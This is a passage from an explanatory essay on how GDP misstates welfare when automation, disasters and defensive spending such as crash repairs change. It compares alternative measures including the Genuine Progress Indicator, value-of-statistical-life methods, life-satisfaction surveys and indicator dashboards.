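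An extra half-hour of breaks would not show up in payroll records, so it is consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which found almost no change in hours. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Jiang and colleagues, who compared whole occupations rather than individual users and non-users.

### Chosen leisure and unemployment

Suppose two women each work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, then drop to 30 hours and spend the extra time watching television. The first asked for shorter hours because she valued the time at $25 an hour. She gives up $200 a week in pay for time worth $250 to her, so she gains $50. The second lost the hours when her employer installed a machine. If the extra time is worth only $5 an hour to her, she loses $200 in pay and gets time worth $50, which leaves her $150 a week worse off.

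The two women's diaries would be identical. A researcher who valued all free time at the wage would add $200 for each woman and conclude that neither had gained or lost.

Recessions show how misleading it could be to value all freed time at people's old wages. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, in *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), found that about 30 percent of the paid hours Americans lost went into unpaid work and about half into leisure, mostly sleep and television. Valuing those hours at old wages would offset about four-fifths of the lost pay.

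The same problem affects household production accounts. In 2020, Americans' unpaid work rose from 300 billion to 308 billion hours. Bridgman and colleagues found that average hours hardly changed among people with jobs or people without them. The total rose mainly because women left employment, and women without jobs did about nine hours more unpaid work a week than women with jobs. The account valued those hours at the same wage whether a woman had wanted to leave her job or had lost it.

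Researchers can partly separate leisure people want from time without work that they don't want by combining time-use diaries with questions about whether people have a job, are looking for one or would like more hours. The American Time Use Survey allows this because it recruits from households that have already taken part in the Current Population Survey, the country's main employment survey. Even then, a courier who lost his job to a robot and gave up looking for another may describe himself as retired, and so may a colleague who was glad to stop working.

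## Disasters, accidents and spending that repairs harm

When a flood destroys a house or other existing wealth, GDP does not subtract the loss, but it does count the building of a replacement. People therefore often say that disasters raise GDP. By the same logic, a technology that prevents damage might lower GDP.

### How a disaster enters the accounts

According to BEA, a disaster lowers GDP when businesses close, tourists cancel trips or firms lose equipment they need, and raises it when people repair and replace what they lost. BEA does not publish a figure for either effect. Its construction data include rebuilding but don't separate it from other building work, and cancelled spending isn't recorded. Any claim that a hurricane added or subtracted half a point of growth therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it.

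If property damage or insurance payouts exceed 0.1 percent of GDP (about $23 billion in 2021), BEA records the damage in a separate account of changes in the country's assets. It treats the payouts, which shift the loss from the homeowner to the insurer without reducing it, as capital transfers rather than income.

### A $100 million storm

Suppose a storm destroys $100 million of buildings in a region with a GDP of $1 billion, and builders replace $60 million of them within the year. The storm interrupts no other production. In one version, the builders would otherwise have been out of work, and households' total consumption stays the same. In the other, the builders leave jobs making clothes and furniture, so households consume $60 million less.

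| $ million | No storm | Idle workers rebuild | Workers leave other jobs to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 850 | 850 | 790 |
| Investment, including rebuilding | 150 | 210 | 210 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,060 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary depreciation | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Net domestic product | 850 | 910 | 850 |
| Storm damage | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Change in wealth | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Net domestic product minus storm damage | 850 | 810 | 750 |

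When idle workers rebuild after a storm, GDP rises by $60 million, or 6 percent, although the region ends the year with $40 million less in buildings. Net domestic product also rises by $60 million, because statisticians do not count the storm damage as depreciation.

If the same workers had put up $60 million of new buildings without a storm, GDP would also have been $1,060 million, but the region would have been $60 million richer instead of $40 million poorer. Output rises because idle people get work. In a slump, a disaster may prompt spending that owners or governments would otherwise have put off, but they could have spent the money on something new.

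When the builders come from other jobs, GDP and net domestic product don't change. Households have lost the full $100 million, $60 million of it in clothes and furniture and $40 million in buildings.

In 1850 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat described a boy who breaks a window in his father's shop. Onlookers remark that such accidents at least keep glaziers in business, and the glazier earns six francs for the repair. But the shopkeeper would otherwise have spent the money on something else, such as new shoes, so the shoemaker loses a sale. The shopkeeper would have had a window and a pair of shoes, and now he has only the window. Total sales are the same either way, so GDP doesn't reflect the loss.

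Sometimes the builders would otherwise have been working on factories or offices rather than making things for households. Consumption then holds up at first, but the region ends the year with $100 million less wealth than it would have had and will produce less in later years.

### Counting expected losses as depreciation

Until 2009 BEA did subtract disaster damage from net domestic product, as in the last row of the table. Nakamura and Sliker (2025) report in *Climate Shocks in the Anthropocene Era* that when Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck in 2005, recorded depreciation jumped from an annual rate of $1.49 trillion to $1.90 trillion, then fell back to $1.56 trillion a quarter later. Because statisticians state quarterly figures at annual rates, a single loss of roughly $100 billion looked like $400 billion. National income fell at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in one quarter and rose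 at 18.9 percent in the next, while nominal GDP grew throughout.

The 2008 edition of the international rulebook moved such losses out of depreciation, largely to prevent these swings. Under its rules, depreciation covers wear, normal obsolescence and "normal accidental damage". Losses from major earthquakes, exceptionally severe hurricanes, wars and toxic spills go into the separate account of asset changes. Another argument for the change is that net domestic product measures production, and the value of old houses destroyed by a hurricane is a poor guide to how much people produced that quarter or how many had jobs.

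Nakamura and Sliker object that some disaster damage has become normal. They propose counting the expected yearly loss as depreciation and recording only differences from that amount in the asset account. If the region could expect a $100 million storm once every ten years, statisticians would add $10 million to depreciation every year. With repair workers drawn from other jobs, net domestic product would be $840 million with or without a storm, and the asset account would record the other $90 million of damage in a storm year.

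Nakamura and Sliker combined two imperfect sources to estimate the expected loss for the United States. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) counted weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion in 2023 prices, and found 3.3 a year in the 1980s and 17 a year from 2014 to 2023. But its costs include lost crops and interrupted business as well as damage to assets. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts only damage to assets, but mostly from the very largest disasters. From 1980 to 2023, NOAA's costs total $2.5 trillion and BEA's total $0.8 trillion. Nakamura and Sliker use the midpoint.

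On that basis, expected losses grew by 4.9 percent a year after inflation, doubling about every 14 years, and reached $90 billion in 2023. They rose from 0.12 to 0.40 percent of net domestic product. Subtracting them would lower growth in net domestic product by only 0.007 percentage points a year, but it would have lowered net investment, which is what the country adds to its stock of buildings and equipment, by 7 percent in 2023. Nakamura and Sliker call the estimates crude and do not separate the increase due to climate change from the increase due to building in risky places.

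The proposal smooths the losses, so it would not show that people were worse off in a particular year. In 2017, a year of severe storms and fires, actual damage rose to 1.0 percent of net domestic product, from 0.2 percent the year before. Subtracting all of it would have cut that year's growth from about 2.3 to 1.5 percent, which Nakamura and Sliker think may have described the change in well-being better. But growth would then have looked unusually high the following year, only because damage fell. In an earlier version of the work, *The Increasing Pace of Weather-Related Cost Shocks*, Sliker and Nakamura (2023) suggest putting the unsmoothed losses in a supplementary account.

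### What happens to output after disasters

This accounting shows only that a disaster could raise GDP. Whether it does depends on how much production the disaster interrupts and what the rebuilding displaces. The idea that disasters are good for GDP probably arose because construction often booms for a year or two afterwards.

Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, tested the idea on 6,712 tropical cyclones from 1950 to 2008. They used weather records to reconstruct each storm's winds, because the government damage reports that earlier researchers often relied on depend on a country's wealth and politics. From these they calculated the average wind speed across each country in each year. They then compared each country's growth before and after storms, allowing for its long-run trend and for worldwide good and bad years. The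 timing of the storms is close to random, since nobody can predict a cyclone's path more than a few days ahead.

The study compared four possible effects of a storm on the economy. Rebuilding might stimulate growth from the start. Growth might suffer at first but end up higher, as modern equipment replaces old. Income might fall and then return to its earlier trend, or it might never catch up. Only the last possibility fitted the data. Growth was slightly slower for about fifteen years after a storm, and income per person had not recovered within twenty years.

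| Size of the year's cyclone exposure | Income per person 20 years later, compared with no cyclone |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation | −3.6% |
| 90th percentile | −7.4% |
| 99th percentile | −14.9% |

Most of these countries still grew, but they ended up poorer than they would have been without the cyclones. The loss built up slowly, so someone glancing at a chart of their GDP wouldn't notice it. Hsiang and Jina found this pattern in rich and poor countries alike, though countries used to cyclones lost less. One explanation they discuss is a version of Bastiat's window, in which families replace their homes with money that would otherwise have paid for productive investment.

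The size of the losses is harder to accept than their direction. When Hsiang and Jina use their estimates to simulate a world without cyclones, storms account for a gap of 6.2 percentage points between the yearly growth rates of China and the Philippines. The actual gap was 5.6 points, so differences in economic policy would have nothing left to explain. Hsiang and Jina advise caution about these simulations.

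Other researchers find smaller losses or none. *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* compares countries struck by large disasters with weighted averages of similar countries that escaped them. Only extremely large disasters reduced output, and that result came from two cases followed by political revolutions. After allowing for the revolutions, even these disasters had no significant effect. *Natural Disasters and Scarring Effects* (2022), an International Monetary Fund paper, cites work by Barone and Mocetti on two Italian earthquakes. Neither earthquake changed growth significantly in the short run, but long-run growth was better where institutions were stronger.

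The best evidence that disasters can raise income comes from local data. *The Local Economic Impact of Natural Disasters* (2025) covers nearly four decades of American county data and finds that income per person was higher eight years after disasters that triggered federal aid. The gain was larger where damage was greater, which suggests that aid and insurance money drove the recovery. Most of that money comes from taxpayers and policyholders elsewhere, so a county can gain even if the country as a whole loses. Income figures also leave out the homes and belongings that residents lost. Rebuilding can raise local output, but these studies don't support a general rule that disasters raise a nation's GDP.

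### What car crashes cost

Economists call spending that repairs or prevents harm defensive spending. It returns people to where they were or improves their chance of staying there. Crash repairs are an everyday example. In a US government report, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimate that crashes in 2019 had an economic cost of $340 billion. They describe the resources involved as diverted from more productive uses "to merely maintain the status quo", which is also Bastiat's point. Including victims' pain, disability and lost years of life brings the total to $1.37 trillion.

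| Cost of American crashes in 2019 | $ billion | Direct effect on GDP of preventing the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 115 | Lower, as people buy fewer repairs and replacement cars |
| Medical care | 31 | Lower |
| Legal, insurance, emergency and workplace costs | 51 | Mostly lower |
| Congestion | 36 | Slightly lower, as drivers burn less fuel in traffic jams |
| Lost paid work | 76 | Higher |
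| Lost unpaid work at home | 31 | None |
| Lost quality of life | About 1,030 | None |

The first three rows come to about $197 billion, or 0.9 percent of GDP. This is a rough upper limit on the spending that would disappear if all crashes stopped, because owners leave some dents unrepaired, a delivery company's repairs are only an intermediate purchase, and the medical figure includes care that victims will need for years to come. People who avoided death or injury would also produce more, which would raise GDP.

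The gain in welfare would be several times larger than any of these effects on output. Its exact size depends on how researchers value a life. Blincoe and colleagues use studies of what people will pay to reduce small risks of death or injury, and put the full cost of each death at $11.3 million, of which 86 percent is lost quality of life.

Blincoe and colleagues estimate that in 2019 seat belts saved 14,653 lives, prevented 450,000 serious injuries and avoided $93 billion in medical care, lost work and other economic costs. Seat belts have reduced demand for hospitals and undertakers for decades, and American GDP has still grown several-fold over that time.

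### Automated vehicles

Driverless cars might prevent many of the remaining crashes. The best recent evidence concerns Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The researchers work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group.

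During the study period, companies had to report even trivial scrapes involving driverless cars, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each driverless incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

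Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively few miles. The comparison excludes freeways, which the cars did not use. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which reduces injuries however well the cars drive. Empty cars also add traffic, and if robotaxis lead to many more miles of driving, there could be as many crashes as before even at a lower rate per mile. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate only about one car would have been in a fatal crash over the same distance, so the absence of deaths proves little. Rates for Waymo's competitors can't be calculated because they don't publish their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

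Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and cover 271 million driverless miles. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Its results broadly agree with those of Teoh and colleagues, although both rely on the same crash reports and on mileage figures from Waymo.

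Insurance claims are closer to what GDP records because they track money. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo (2024) found that its cars had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models with features such as automatic braking. These are liability claims, which other people make against Waymo, so they leave out most of the damage other drivers do to Waymo's cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often. The cars also carry expensive sensors that a slight bump can break. Spending on repairs may therefore fall by less than the number of crashes.

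### Where the savings go

Suppose a town's households spend $10 million a year on crash repairs, and safer cars cut that to $3 million. If households spend the other $7 million on restaurant meals and the town's surplus mechanics find work of equal value, GDP stays the same, but people have restaurant meals as well as undamaged cars. Similarly, the shopkeeper in Bastiat's parable of the broken window could have bought shoes with the money he spent replacing the glass.

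As with the couriers, GDP falls by the full $7 million only if the mechanics find no other work. Unlike with cheaper parcel deliveries, a better price index would not remove the fall, because the town actually produces fewer repairs. Hulten and Nakamura would call the safer car an output-saving innovation.

### A cure that ends treatment

A cure for cancer is a more extreme example. Kevin Drum, discussing an argument by his fellow journalist Matthew Yglesias, writes that a pill that cured cancer might reduce GDP by ending spending on cancer care. Yglesias reasons that hospitals sell treatment rather than recovery, and that cancer patients already buy a lot of treatment.

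Suppose 1,000 patients a year each receive $100,000 of chemotherapy, and a $1,000 pill then replaces it. Spending drops from $100 million to $1 million. The effect on measured real output depends on how statisticians define the product. If they classify the pill as a cheaper way to treat the same illness, they record a 99 percent price cut and no fall in output. If they classify it as an unrelated new drug, they record a 99 percent fall in output. Even the first method misses most of the benefit when chemotherapy often failed, because it counts a patient who died after chemotherapy the same as one the pill cured.

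As with the wonder drug, total GDP would fall only if doctors and nurses found no other work. Hospitals with waiting lists would have other patients for them to treat. A country might also use some of the gain to lower taxes or insurance premiums, and households would spend most of the money they saved.

### Spending on contests

Some spending offsets other people's actions rather than harm from nature or accidents. In *Is Productivity Growth Becoming Irrelevant?*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Adair Turner imagines a hundred farmers who feed a country until better methods let fifty do the job. Of the other fifty, twenty-five become criminals and twenty-five become police. Statisticians value policing at what it costs, so measured output rises, but nobody is better off than when all hundred were farming.

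Turner thinks much skilled work is of this kind, including a good deal of litigation, advertising, election campaigning and financial trading. Its effect on GDP depends on who pays. Divorce lawyers add to GDP because their clients are final buyers, but commercial lawyers don't, because companies' legal bills are an intermediate purchase. When firms spend more fighting each other, more people work without adding to final output, and measured productivity slows.

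Automating lawyers' work in disputes could lower GDP without leaving either side worse off. Suppose a divorcing couple would spend $20,000 each on lawyers, but each instead pays $100 for AI that leads them to the same settlement. Their spending on the divorce falls by $39,800, and so does GDP unless they spend the money on something else. If two companies settled a contract dispute this way, their combined profits would rise by the amount they saved, and GDP would not change.

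The savings may not last, because cheaper legal work gives each side a reason to file more claims. Turner also goes too far when he lists legal services and policing among activities that cannot increase welfare. A lawyer may win a fair settlement for a spouse who would otherwise have got nothing, and the risk of being sued or arrested deters some people from cheating others. Turner notes that financial and business services grew from 13.2 percent of American jobs in 1992 to 18 percent by 2017, but that category includes much useful work, and he doesn't estimate how much of it only offsets other people's work.

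## Broader measures of welfare and what each would record

Since the 1970s economists have proposed measures that leave out spending on things like policing and crash repairs, or that add what GDP omits, such as free time. Some combine their components into one number, while others list several indicators side by side. The couriers provide a way to compare these measures, because a measure of welfare should give different results for a courier who has retired on full pay and one who can't find work.

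### Nordhaus and Tobin's measure

Nordhaus and Tobin (1972), in *Is Growth Obsolete?*, estimated how much Americans could enjoy each year without making their successors poorer. They began with gross national product, a measure similar to GDP. They subtracted worn-out capital and what they called "regrettable" spending, which people don't want for its own sake, such as commuting, policing and national defence. They added the value of leisure, unpaid work, and the services people get from their cars, appliances and public buildings. They also deducted an amount for the unpleasantness of city life, which they estimated from the higher pay in crowded places.

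| United States, 1965 | $ billion, 1958 prices |
|---|---|
| Gross national product | 618 |
| Worn-out capital, including household goods, education and health | −147 |
| Regrettable spending | −94 |
| Leisure | +627 |
| Unpaid work | +295 |
| Services of household and public capital | +79 |
| Unpleasantness of city life | −35 |
| Investment needed to keep up with growth | −102 |
| Measure of economic welfare | 1,241 |

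Leisure makes up half of the total. Nordhaus and Tobin valued an hour of it at the wage a person could have earned. This is simple for a single year, but to compare years, they also had to decide whether an hour of free time was worth more in 1965 than in 1929. If leisure hasn't improved, an hour should count the same in both years. If new technology, such as television, has improved free time as much as machines have improved work, the value of an hour should grow with real wages. They faced the same choice for unpaid work.

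| Assumption | Welfare per person in 1965 (1929 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Neither leisure nor unpaid work has improved | 119 |
| Only unpaid work has improved (their preferred version) | 143 |
| Both have improved | 226 |
| Net national product per person, for comparison | 188 |

Welfare therefore grew either much more slowly than output or considerably faster, depending on an assumption that is very hard to test.

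One result holds under all three assumptions. Between 1945 and 1947, as the United States demobilised, gross national product fell by 13 percent after inflation, while welfare from current consumption rose by between 1 and 2 percent per person. Economists have rarely measured falling output and rising welfare in the same country at the same time. The cause here was the end of a war rather than a new technology, and the result depends on counting defence as worth nothing in itself. Nordhaus and Tobin argued that defence spending had grown from $0.5 billion to $50 billion between 1929 and 1965 without making the country correspondingly safer, but they admitted that it was hard to decide which spending to count as regrettable.

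Nordhaus and Tobin's figures for the Great Depression are harder to believe. Net national product per person fell by 22 percent between 1929 and 1935, but in their preferred version welfare from current consumption rose by 8 percent. This was mainly because the value of leisure per person rose by 13 percent in those six years, compared with 2 percent over the following thirty. They wrote that welfare can rise while output falls if people choose to work less, but many Americans in 1935 had not chosen their extra free time.

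### Jones and Klenow's comparison of countries

In their 2016 paper *Beyond GDP?*, the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy into a single measure of welfare, λ. They imagined someone about to live a whole life in a country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor there, or how long they will live. λ is the factor by which everyone's consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied for that person to be indifferent between living there and living in another country. If λ is 0.9, life in the other country is as good as life in a United States where everyone consumes 10 percent less.

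In a simplified version,

log λ = u × (e − e_US)/e_US + log(c/c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption and ℓ is the share of waking time people don't spend working. The function v gives the value of that free time, and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. The first term multiplies the extra years of life by u, the value of an average year in the other country. Inequality lowers λ because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already consumes a lot.

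France's GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure in 2005, and the French consumed a smaller share of what they produced. But they lived about three years longer than Americans and worked 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877. Jones and Klenow's full calculation, which also allows for inequality in working hours, puts French welfare at 92 percent of the American level.

| France compared with the United States, 2005 | Multiplies the result by | Running total (US = 100) |
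|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | | 67 |
| Lower share of output consumed | 0.86 | 58 |
| Longer lives | 1.17 | 67 |
| More leisure | 1.09 | 73 |
| Less unequal consumption | 1.11 | 81 |
| Less unequal leisure | 1.13 | 92 |

This is strong evidence that two rich countries can be much closer in welfare than in output. But the method is unsuitable for judging job losses because it counts every hour that a person does not work as leisure. *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) assumes 5,840 waking hours a year, so a courier who loses a 2,000-hour job goes from 66 percent leisure to 100 percent. With the paper's baseline values, the courier would be better off unless the lost pay cut their consumption by more than about half, a conclusion that someone looking for work would probably reject.

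The appendix lists other limitations. The measure covers a single year, so it works poorly when a country is changing quickly, as it might during rapid automation. It assumes everyone has the same preferences. With some of the values Jones and Klenow tried, a year of life had negative value for some people in the poorest countries, so living longer would count as a loss. They also left out the environment. *Air quality in welfare accounting* extends their method to environmental conditions and finds that omitting these can substantially overstate or understate a country's relative welfare.

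### The Genuine Progress Indicator

The Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) subtracts many more costs than Nordhaus and Tobin's measure does. It grew out of an index that Herman Daly and John Cobb published in 1989. Researchers start with household consumption and reduce it when income becomes more unequal. They add unpaid work and the services of durable goods, then subtract the costs of crime, car crashes, commuting, pollution and the depletion of natural resources. Most versions also subtract the costs of underemployment and lost leisure.

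The GPI captures the benefit of safer cars better than GDP does because it subtracts the cost of crashes. When households spend money on restaurant meals instead of car repairs, the GPI rises while GDP stays the same.

In 2013 Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues combined estimates for 17 countries and found that GPI per person had peaked in 1978, although GDP per person kept growing. Supporters of the indicator often cite this as evidence that growth stopped making people better off.

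The finding depends heavily on how researchers value each cost. Early versions deducted the cost of replacing every barrel of oil with renewable fuel, and assumed this cost rose by 3 percent a year. The deduction therefore doubled every 24 years even if oil use stayed the same. Researchers also added each year's environmental damage to a running total and subtracted the whole total every year. The economist Eric Neumayer showed in 2000 that without such assumptions, much of the gap between GDP and these indexes could disappear.

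The treatment of inequality is just as open to dispute. The usual method divides consumption by the ratio of the current Gini coefficient to its value in a base year. If the coefficient rises from 0.39 to 0.47, this reduces measured consumption by 17 percent. Kandasamy's method, which multiplies consumption by one minus the Gini coefficient, would reduce it by only 13 percent for the same change. Neither figure is based on evidence about how much inequality harms people.

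The GPI is expressed in money and lists each deduction, so readers can replace any value they reject. But the total adds together items as different as the cost of crime and the loss of wetlands, so revising a single value can raise or lower it, and people who disagree about the values will disagree about whether welfare is rising.

### What people will pay to stay alive

Nobody has a complete list of what makes life better, let alone a price for each item. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) avoids the need for such a list by looking at how people trade money against the risk of death. If life is getting better in any way, people have more to lose by dying and should be willing to pay more to reduce that risk.

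Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, quotes the example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s. Rothschild died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More of the goods available in 1836 would hardly have helped him, so the growth that mattered most was in goods that did not yet exist.

Suppose workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year. Together, 10,000 of these workers receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It reflects how much money people require to accept small risks, not how much they would require to accept certain death.

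Now let W be the value a worker places on the rest of their life, in units of wellbeing, and m the wellbeing they get from one more dollar. The extra risk costs them W/10,000, and the extra pay is worth 1,000 × m. If the pay is just enough, the two are equal, so

VSL = W / m = $10 million.

A rise in the VSL can therefore mean that life has become better or that an extra dollar matters less, as it does when people get richer. To separate the two, Trammell and Jones use interest rates. Someone who saves a dollar at 5 percent interest can spend $1.05 next year. If they are content with how much they save, a dollar must be worth about 5 percent less to them next year than now, apart from an allowance for impatience. With an interest rate of i and impatience of ρ, the value of a dollar falls by i − ρ a year. This gives

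growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in VSL + ρ − i.

The formula uses a VSL in current dollars and a nominal interest rate, so it needs no price index. Price cuts that an index would miss, such as those for parcels, AI or legal services, don't affect it. The formula also captures free services, safer streets and cleaner air if they make people value their lives more.

Trammell and Jones estimate that in the United States between 1940 and 2024, the VSL grew by 6.0 percent a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. Assuming impatience of 1 percent, they find that lifetime wellbeing grew by 2.3 percent a year, or almost sevenfold over the period. If they instead assume that the VSL rose in proportion to income, they get a little over fivefold. The usual method, which converts consumption into wellbeing with a fixed formula, gives roughly a doubling.

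| Period | VSL growth, % a year | Interest rate, % | Growth in lifetime wellbeing, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |

The figures for individual periods are much less convincing than the total. By these figures, lifetime wellbeing nearly tripled in the 1940s, when the government was holding interest rates down to finance the war, and has fallen by about a fifth since 1980, a period that includes the arrival of the internet. The fall may be due to a change in sources. The estimates up to 1980 come from a study of wages and fatal accidents in census data, while the 2024 figure is the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation uses to judge safety measures. Any inconsistency between the two sources would look like a change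 in wellbeing after 1980.

The total is also very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones start with the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, and add one percentage point because investors accept a lower return on bills that are easy to sell. But many households pay far more to borrow, and shares have earned far more than Treasury bills. Each extra percentage point of interest lowers annual growth by one point, which over 84 years divides the final result by about 2.3.

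| Interest rate | Lifetime wellbeing in 2024 (1940 = 1), if the VSL rises in proportion to income |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (their main choice) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | About 1 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

With an interest rate 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, the formula would imply that Americans' lifetime wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. Hardly anyone would believe this, because people now live much longer and can buy much more. This may mean that 4 points is too many, but if we choose the interest rate by whether the answer seems reasonable, the formula provides little independent evidence.

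Other assumptions matter almost as much. If the VSL rises by 1.3 percent for every 1 percent rise in income, instead of by 1 percent, the fivefold gain becomes 21-fold. If it rises by only 0.7 percent, most of the gain disappears. Trammell and Jones have not yet settled how to allow for financial risk, and some ways of doing so make growth in wellbeing negative. They call the calculation "just suggestive", according to Pethokoukis. They also point out that people may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good life is, such as declining belief in heaven.

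The approach is promising for AI because it could capture benefits that nobody thought to measure. If chatbots, shorter hours and safer cars make life more worth living, the value of a statistical life (VSL) should rise faster than interest rates and impatience alone would imply. But the formula would not show which of them was responsible, or whether the gains went to households or to couriers. With present data, it could not detect a change as small as 1 percent of output.

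### Asking people how satisfied they are

A more direct method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers then don't have to price leisure or estimate the value of life, because each person weighs the different parts of their own life.

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the general claim that economic growth does not raise happiness. They found that life satisfaction was higher in richer countries and tended to rise as countries grew richer, though not in the United States.

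Surveys of this kind are especially useful for distinguishing unemployment from leisure. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German workers over several years and reported in 1998 that losing a job reduced life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb later found that long-term unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied when they reached retirement, even though their daily lives changed little. They attribute this to people no longer failing to live up to what they think others expect of them. A courier's free time may therefore be worth much more in retirement than in unemployment.

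Life satisfaction answers are less suitable for measuring progress over decades. The scale stops at 10, so average satisfaction cannot grow fivefold from today's levels, however good life becomes. People may also judge their lives by what they see around them, so someone who answered 7 in 1950 and someone who answers 7 now may not be equally well off.

Viscusi (2020), in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks*, notes that the VSL rises and then falls over a lifetime, much as consumption does, whereas reported happiness is lowest in middle age. People seem to put the highest price on survival at about the age when they report being least happy. The two measures can differ because a 45-year-old has more money and more dependants than a 20-year-old, so researchers can't treat them as interchangeable estimates of how good life is. Happiness scores are also ordinal. They rank answers without showing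 whether moving from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as moving from 8 to 9, but researchers who average them treat the two as equal.

An average can also hide a serious loss to a few people. If the town has 2,000 adults and each of the fifteen couriers reports satisfaction one point lower after losing their job, the average falls by less than 0.01 points, too little for any ordinary survey to detect. Statisticians would have to report separate results for people who had lost their jobs.

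### Dashboards

All the single-number measures require someone to decide how much consumption a year of life or an hour of leisure is worth. A dashboard reports several indicators without adding them up, so no one has to make that decision.

The best-known case for dashboards came from a commission that the French president Nicolas Sarkozy set up in 2008 under the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. In their 2009 report, they recommended paying more attention to household income and consumption, how these are distributed, and unpaid work and leisure, and having statistical agencies ask people about life satisfaction. They also argued for reporting sustainability separately from current wellbeing, comparing a combined measure to a single dial that merges a car's speed with its remaining fuel, which would be no use to the driver.

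The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators for every country. The indicators, chosen by an expert group that included Stiglitz, cover peace and human rights, current wellbeing, equality, and the assets that will support future wellbeing. Almost half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments agreed in 2015, so many countries already collect the data for these.

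Several of the indicators would show effects of automation that GDP leaves out:

- household disposable income per person
- the share of people who have no work or less work than they want
- the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care
- the Gini coefficient and the richest 1 percent's share of wealth
- life satisfaction
- the share of young people who are not in work, education or training

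No indicator measures leisure. If a country moved to a four-day week with less pay, disposable income would fall, and the gain in free time would show up only indirectly, perhaps in life satisfaction. The indicator for unpaid work is hard to interpret on its own. It would fall if robots took over the cleaning and rise if a laid-off courier started cooking more, but it would also rise if parents chose to spend more time with their children.

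A dashboard doesn't show whether people are better off overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. The expert group acknowledges this and recommends developing a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on one. They describe two possibilities. The first adjusts a country's disposable income per person upward if inequality is below a fixed reference level and downward if it is above. For example, if the adjustment used one minus the Gini coefficient, a country with an income of $40,000, a coefficient of 0.42 and a reference level of 0.36 would score $36,250. The second would also lower the score for poor health, dirty air or other shortcomings, using weights based on the preferences people state or show through their choices. Researchers have estimated such weights for life expectancy but not for many other items.

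Diane Coyle doubts that dashboards avoid the problem of weights. In the Technology Policy Institute podcast interview *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* (2025), she says the choice of indicators is rather arbitrary. A government that has to approve or reject a project must still trade the indicators off against each other, so it ends up applying unstated weights. She would prefer a national balance sheet covering buildings, skills, health, natural resources and institutions. Economic theory gives some guidance on how to value these assets, though many have no market price. A balance sheet would show whether a country was using up its wealth, but it would reveal less about whether couriers were enjoying their free time this year.

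Another weakness is that the figures for several of the proposed indicators are two to four years old, whereas governments publish GDP every quarter. If automation caused a sudden loss of jobs, employment figures would show it quickly, but much of the dashboard would still reflect conditions before the losses.

Some governments already use such indicators. Britain tracks 59, and Mexico has identified national data for 21 of the 31, according to the United Nations (2026). In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, describe Iceland's 39 indicators, which include life expectancy and work-life balance. They cite Iceland's extension of parental leave to 12 months as an example of the approach. Longer leave supports care that GDP omits, but they don't show that the government would have decided differently without the indicators.

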